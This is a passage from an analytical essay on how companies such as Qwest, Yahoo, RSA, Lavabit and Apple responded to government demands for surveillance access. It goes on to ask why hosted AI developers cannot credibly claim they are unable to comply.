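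To invoke the immunity, the attorney general certifies to the court that the company acted under a court order, a national security letter or an official directive, and the judge then dismisses the case unless the certificate lacks substantial evidence (Willamette Law Online, 2011). The attorney general may also certify that the company gave no help. He can ask the court to keep the grounds secret, so the public cannot tell from a dismissal whether the company cooperated. AT&T's customers challenged the immunity as unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court unanimously rejected their challenge in December 2011.

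The Senate committee that backed immunity feared that without it "the private sector might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests" (quoted in emptywheel, 2009). This argument is serious because a phone company cannot easily check a secret legal opinion during an emergency, and it seems unfair to bankrupt one for believing the attorney general.

But immunity also leads the next company to expect to lose less by conceding, because liability to customers is part of R, the cost of conceding in the earlier model. In that model, the company that would lose $5 billion by conceding gives way once it puts the chance of a wider penalty above 12.6%. If $2 billion of that loss is expected damages, and the company sees an even chance that Congress will cancel them, its expected loss falls to $4 billion and its tipping point to 10%. The 2008 law gave Qwest nothing for having refused.

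### Yahoo's secret challenge

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government direct internet companies to hand over the communications of people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused and, without its users' knowledge, argued in the surveillance court that the directives violated their constitutional rights. The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008.

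The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day if Yahoo still refused. At a flat rate that would have been about $91 million a year, which a company with nearly $7 billion in annual revenue could have paid. The government wanted the fine to double every week, however. After n weeks Yahoo would have owed

$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

which comes to $1.8 billion after ten weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve. Yahoo began to comply in May and appealed. It lost again on 22 August. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) notes that the appeal court published an unclassified version of its opinion in January 2009. That version left out Yahoo's name.

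With the court's permission, officials showed other technology companies documents from Yahoo's failed court challenge to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. A company that knew Yahoo had lost would have had little reason to pay for its own challenge. So the government could use the ruling to press Yahoo's competitors for years before Yahoo could tell its customers that it had fought.

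The evidence on Yahoo's case is very good, because the government released many of the court papers in September 2014 and does not dispute the main facts. It is still incomplete, because Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote that some passages remained "unknown even to our team" (quoted in Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data*, 2014). PBS reported that he also said Yahoo "had to fight every step of the way".

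The threatened fine was severe, but it was not retaliation in the sense that applies to Anthropic. Congress had passed the law, two courts had heard Yahoo's objections, and the fine would have enforced a specific order and ended once Yahoo complied. The process was still flawed, because only the government's lawyers could see everything the judges saw.

### RSA's random-number generator

The US government reportedly used money to influence RSA, a Massachusetts security company, and is not known to have threatened it. RSA sold BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products to encrypt data. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In December 2013 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make a random number generator called Dual EC the default in BSAFE.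 That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year, but only about 3% of the whole company's.

Dual EC relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s and publishes most of the result's x-coordinate as its random output. It also multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the next secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

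d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

An eavesdropper who sees one output can reconstruct sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which reveals the next secret and every number after it. Getting from sQ to sP without d is thought to be infeasible. The NSA supplied the points P and Q and never explained how it chose them.

RSA categorically denied entering into a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its products, and said it had never taken on a project intending to weaken them. It said it chose the generator, Dual EC, in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. That is believable, because the agency had strengthened encryption before. In the 1970s it altered a proposed government cipher in ways that looked suspicious, and researchers later found that some of the changes protected the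 cipher against an attack they had not known about at the time.

However, RSA did not deny receiving $10 million, and it did not adequately explain why it kept using the Dual EC generator for years after two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in 2007. RSA said it had relied on the US standards institute, which kept Dual EC in its standard. It told customers to stop using the generator only in September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had led the institute to advise against it. The evidence that the generator could hide a back door is strong because it is mathematical. The evidence for the payment comes from anonymous sources, and there is no public evidence that RSA knew about a back door when it agreed to the deal.

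RSA fought the government's plans in the 1990s for a chip with built-in police access. If Reuters' account is right, an agency that had lost that argument later got much of what it wanted through a modest contract and a default setting that most customers would never have looked at.

### Lavabit's closure

Ladar Levison was the sole owner and operator of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 410,000 users. In June 2013 a federal court ordered him to help the FBI record the metadata of one account, such as who was writing to whom. The government kept the account holder's name secret, but a redaction error in 2016 revealed that it was Snowden.

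Levison said he could technically do this but did not want to defeat his own system. The government then obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private encryption keys. The keys protected every customer's connection, so an agency that held them could in principle have read all customers' traffic, including the passwords that unlocked stored mail. Levison offered to collect the one user's metadata himself for a few thousand dollars. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time and would have had to trust him to gather it.

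On 2 August Levison handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print, which the government called illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did after two days. On 8 August he shut the service down, writing that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people". He could not say what had happened until a court unsealed the case in October.

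Lavabit did comply, and shutting down limited what the keys could be used for afterwards. The Fourth Circuit upheld the fines in April 2014 without deciding whether the government may demand a key that protects every user. It held that Levison had not properly raised that argument in the lower court, where he had attended one early hearing without a lawyer. The case is very well documented because the orders and transcripts are public. They make the government's case look stronger than Levison's farewell message did, since he could have met the original narrow order without exposing anyone else, and the government demanded the keys after he refused.

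### Apple and the FBI in 2016

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work, but it might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

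Since 2014, Apple had designed its phones so that it could not unlock them for the police. But it could still write a new operating system and sign it so that the phone would accept it. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Its refusal was therefore a choice, as Apple acknowledged. Tim Cook, the chief executive, argued in an open letter that the software would put other customers at risk and that governments would ask for it again.

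The Justice Department replied that the order concerned one phone, whose legal owner had agreed to the search, and that Apple was protecting its brand. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott. Apple risked a contempt ruling but not exclusion from other government business. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay. A week later it announced that it had got into the phone with outside help.

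No court reviewed the order against Apple on its merits. A magistrate judge in New York had ruled for Apple in a similar case, which suggests that Apple might have won, but that ruling did not bind other courts. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not pursued every technical option before going to court. The evidence for this case is the best of any here because both sides argued in public and in writing.

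### Apple in Britain since 2025

Britain made a broader demand of Apple. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting stores the keys to most iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a judge orders it to. Early in 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The home secretary can enforce such a notice in court, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

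The Washington Post reported the demand in February 2025. Two weeks later Apple withdrew the setting for new users in Britain. It also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025).

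Unlike in 2016, the US government then took Apple's side. Trump compared the demand to what one hears about China. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down", and on 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But in September the Home Office issued a new order, which reportedly applied only to British users, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Two senior British figures then told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. American pressure seems to have protected Apple's American users but not its British ones.

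The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026. On 19 November Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that national security required it to "neither confirm nor deny" this. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the argument failed because anyone with a passing interest already knew about the notice. The judges inferred that the government had authorised press briefings, and it had also allowed Apple to brief American officials. Two members of Congress had complained to the tribunal that Apple could brief the vice-president and the attorney general but not Congress.

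The judges have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the 2016 Act does not let ministers regulate which privacy features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on, and Apple had not set a deadline for people who already had it on to turn it off. They will have to do this themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, because Apple cannot do it for them.

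Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. Apple maintains that it has never built a back door and never will. Both claims can be true, because Apple kept its promise about how the feature works but stopped offering it. A new customer in Manchester therefore faces the same access risk as if Apple had given in, but Apple told its customers about the change, so they can store their data somewhere else.

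The British government's case is similar to the Pentagon's. A British spokesperson said that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has used lawfully for years, and that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Apple's best answer is that if Apple holds a key, hackers can try to steal the key and other governments can demand it, so a British decision could weaken protection against people no British judge supervises.

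### What differed between the cases

The table lists Apple's two disputes separately. Revenue figures are for the year nearest the demand.

| Company | Secrecy | Substitutes open to the government | Legal recourse | Size | Able to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | Classified; public from 2006 | Other carriers | Free to decline; no court tested the retaliation claim | About $20 billion | Yes |
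| Cooperating carriers, from 2001 | Classified; press reports from 2005 | Few, as each ran its own network | Could have insisted on a court order | Among the largest US companies | Yes |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Secret court; named in 2013 | None for Yahoo's own users | One challenge and one appeal | About $7 billion | Yes |
| RSA, from 2004 | Confidential contract; press report in 2013 | Other toolkits | Free to decline | About $310 million | Yes |
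| Lavabit, 2013 | Sealed for about three months | None for the targeted account | Federal courts, under seal | One owner-operator | Yes, but the keys exposed every user |
| Apple, 2016 | Public | An outside hacking firm | Open federal court | $234 billion | Only by writing new software |
| Apple in Britain, from 2025 | Officially secret until November 2026 | Hacking individual devices | A tribunal that sits partly in secret | $391 billion | Only by changing or withdrawing the product |

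A company's size is a poor predictor of how it responds to state pressure. Lavabit, the smallest company, closed, while Apple, the largest, defied the FBI in the United States but later withdrew a feature in Britain. Whether the company faced a request or a binding order matters more. Qwest turned down a request and kept refusing. Yahoo, Lavabit and Apple in Britain faced orders, and each obeyed or stopped offering the service. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits this pattern. It refused the Pentagon's contract terms but switched off two models within hours of an order from the Commerce Department. Apple was the exception in 2016, when it resisted an order that it could appeal before obeying.

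The FBI's success with an outside firm also shows that a substitute can end a dispute. Rival suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, but the FBI only wanted the contents of one phone, and once it had them it no longer needed Apple's help. A substitute is more likely to protect a company that refuses to help if the government wants a particular result than if it wants to establish who sets the rules.

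### Designing a product so that its maker cannot comply

A government's threat works only if the company can comply. Suppose a government values access to some data at 10, in invented units, and carrying out a penalty would leave it 2 worse off through lawsuits and lost services. It may well threaten a company that can comply, hoping to gain the 10, but if it penalizes one that can't, it loses 2 and gains nothing. A company that gives up its ability to comply therefore makes itself a less attractive target. Economists call this a commitment, a step that removes one's own later options in order to change what someone else does.

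Encryption for which the company holds no key is more reliable than a promise to protect data because it doesn't depend on anyone's courage. The company cannot hand over a key it never had, even if it has a new chief executive, a frightened board or a large fine to pay. This encryption also protects customers against employees, hackers and foreign governments. But it blocks justified requests for data as well, and users who lose all their keys lose their data.

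A company that designs its product so that it cannot read customers' data may still be able to help a government get that data. Lavabit encrypted its paying customers' stored mail so that reading it required their passwords, but the passwords passed through Lavabit's server, and anyone with the key that protected those connections could obtain them. In 2016, Apple could not open a locked phone but could write software that would help the FBI do so.

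The government may also punish the company to warn others. If the penalty in the example deters other companies from adopting the same design, and the government values that deterrence at 5, it has a net gain of 3 from punishing a company that can't comply.

A government can also regulate a product's design, as Britain did when it required Apple to keep the ability to access users' data before any particular suspect had been identified. In the United States, a 1994 law requires telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap. The same law doesn't require a carrier to decrypt messages if it doesn't hold the keys, so carriers may still offer encryption that they can't break. Companies can rely on being unable to comply only as long as legislators allow it. If the law changes, a company can still choose between changing the product and leaving the market.

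### Why this carries over poorly to hosted AI models

An AI developer that runs its own model has nearly everything it would need to comply with a state's demand. It holds the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. It also writes the model's standing instructions and runs the classifiers that block requests. A model that refuses to help with surveillance does so because the developer trained it to refuse, and the developer can retrain it with different examples, usually using far less computing power than it took to build the model.

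Developers have already shown that they can loosen their safety limits for a government. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov under looser rules than its commercial models, and Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. In 2016, Apple could argue that writing the software the FBI wanted would be an unusual burden. A developer that releases a new version every few months would find it hard to argue the same about retraining a model. The D.C. Circuit also relied on this constant retraining when it discounted Anthropic's evidence that the company has no kill switch.

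Installing the model on the customer's own network removes some of the developer's power to enforce its limits. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has installed, so it cannot stop a use it has prohibited. OpenAI kept its model in the cloud and can block a prohibited use, so a government can press it to stop blocking. Neither arrangement gives a developer what Advanced Data Protection gave Apple, a product that kept working for customers while Apple could not meet the demand for their data.

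Some narrower kinds of inability to comply may carry over to AI developers. A developer that deletes conversations quickly, or processes them in hardware that it can't inspect, has little to hand over when an investigator asks for a user's records. This protects users' privacy but doesn't limit what the model will do. A developer could also leave dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data. Restoring the missing knowledge would take more work than undoing a refusal, but a government that had the right documents could supply them, and the developer could still train the model on them. Leaving out material also wouldn't prevent a model from being used for surveillance, which needs only ordinary skills, such as summarising records and matching names, that a model must have to be worth selling.

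A hosted model's limits therefore last only as long as the developer chooses to keep them. Contracts, laws and directors willing to refuse can make that choice easier, but the developer cannot truthfully say it has no choice.

### The compliance nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample of how companies respond to governments. A company that refuses may sue, close or publish an open letter, all of which leave a record. A company that agrees has a reason to keep silent, as does the government, and the law often forbids the company to speak. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* points out that British technical capability notices come with gagging orders. In February 2026 the British information regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to say whether it held any information about an Apple notice, although newspapers had been writing about the notice for a year (ICO, *Secretary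 of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

An invented example shows how badly the publicly known cases can mislead. Suppose governments make 100 secret demands, and companies comply with 80 and resist 20. If the public eventually learns about 5% of the compliance and 75% of the resistance, it will know of 4 cases of compliance and 15 of resistance. It would then conclude that companies resist 79% of the time, when they actually resist 20% of the time.

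Much of the cooperation described above came to light by accident. The public learned about AT&T's room from a retired technician, and about RSA's reported contract after Snowden took documents from the NSA. Without those two people, the list would consist mostly of companies that fought. Some refusals may also stay hidden because a company says no in private and an official lets the matter drop, which would make companies look more compliant than they are. Hidden refusals are probably less common than hidden agreements, since a company that has refused can gain customers by saying so, as Apple did.

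The record of penalties is distorted in a similar way. When a threat works, the company gives in before the state imposes a penalty. The recorded penalties therefore come from disputes in which the threat failed, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how often threats succeed.

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" terms is less secret than most such demands, because officials announced the policy and named the companies that accepted it. It is harder to find out about confidential waivers, private requests to hold back a model, and changes to a model's behaviour that no policy page records. The older cases suggest how long these concessions can stay hidden. The press revealed the warrantless surveillance programme about four years after it began, Yahoo's name came out after about five years, and RSA's reported contract came out after about nine. If AI developers' secret concessions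 surface at the same speed, the public will learn between 2030 and 2035 about those made in 2026.
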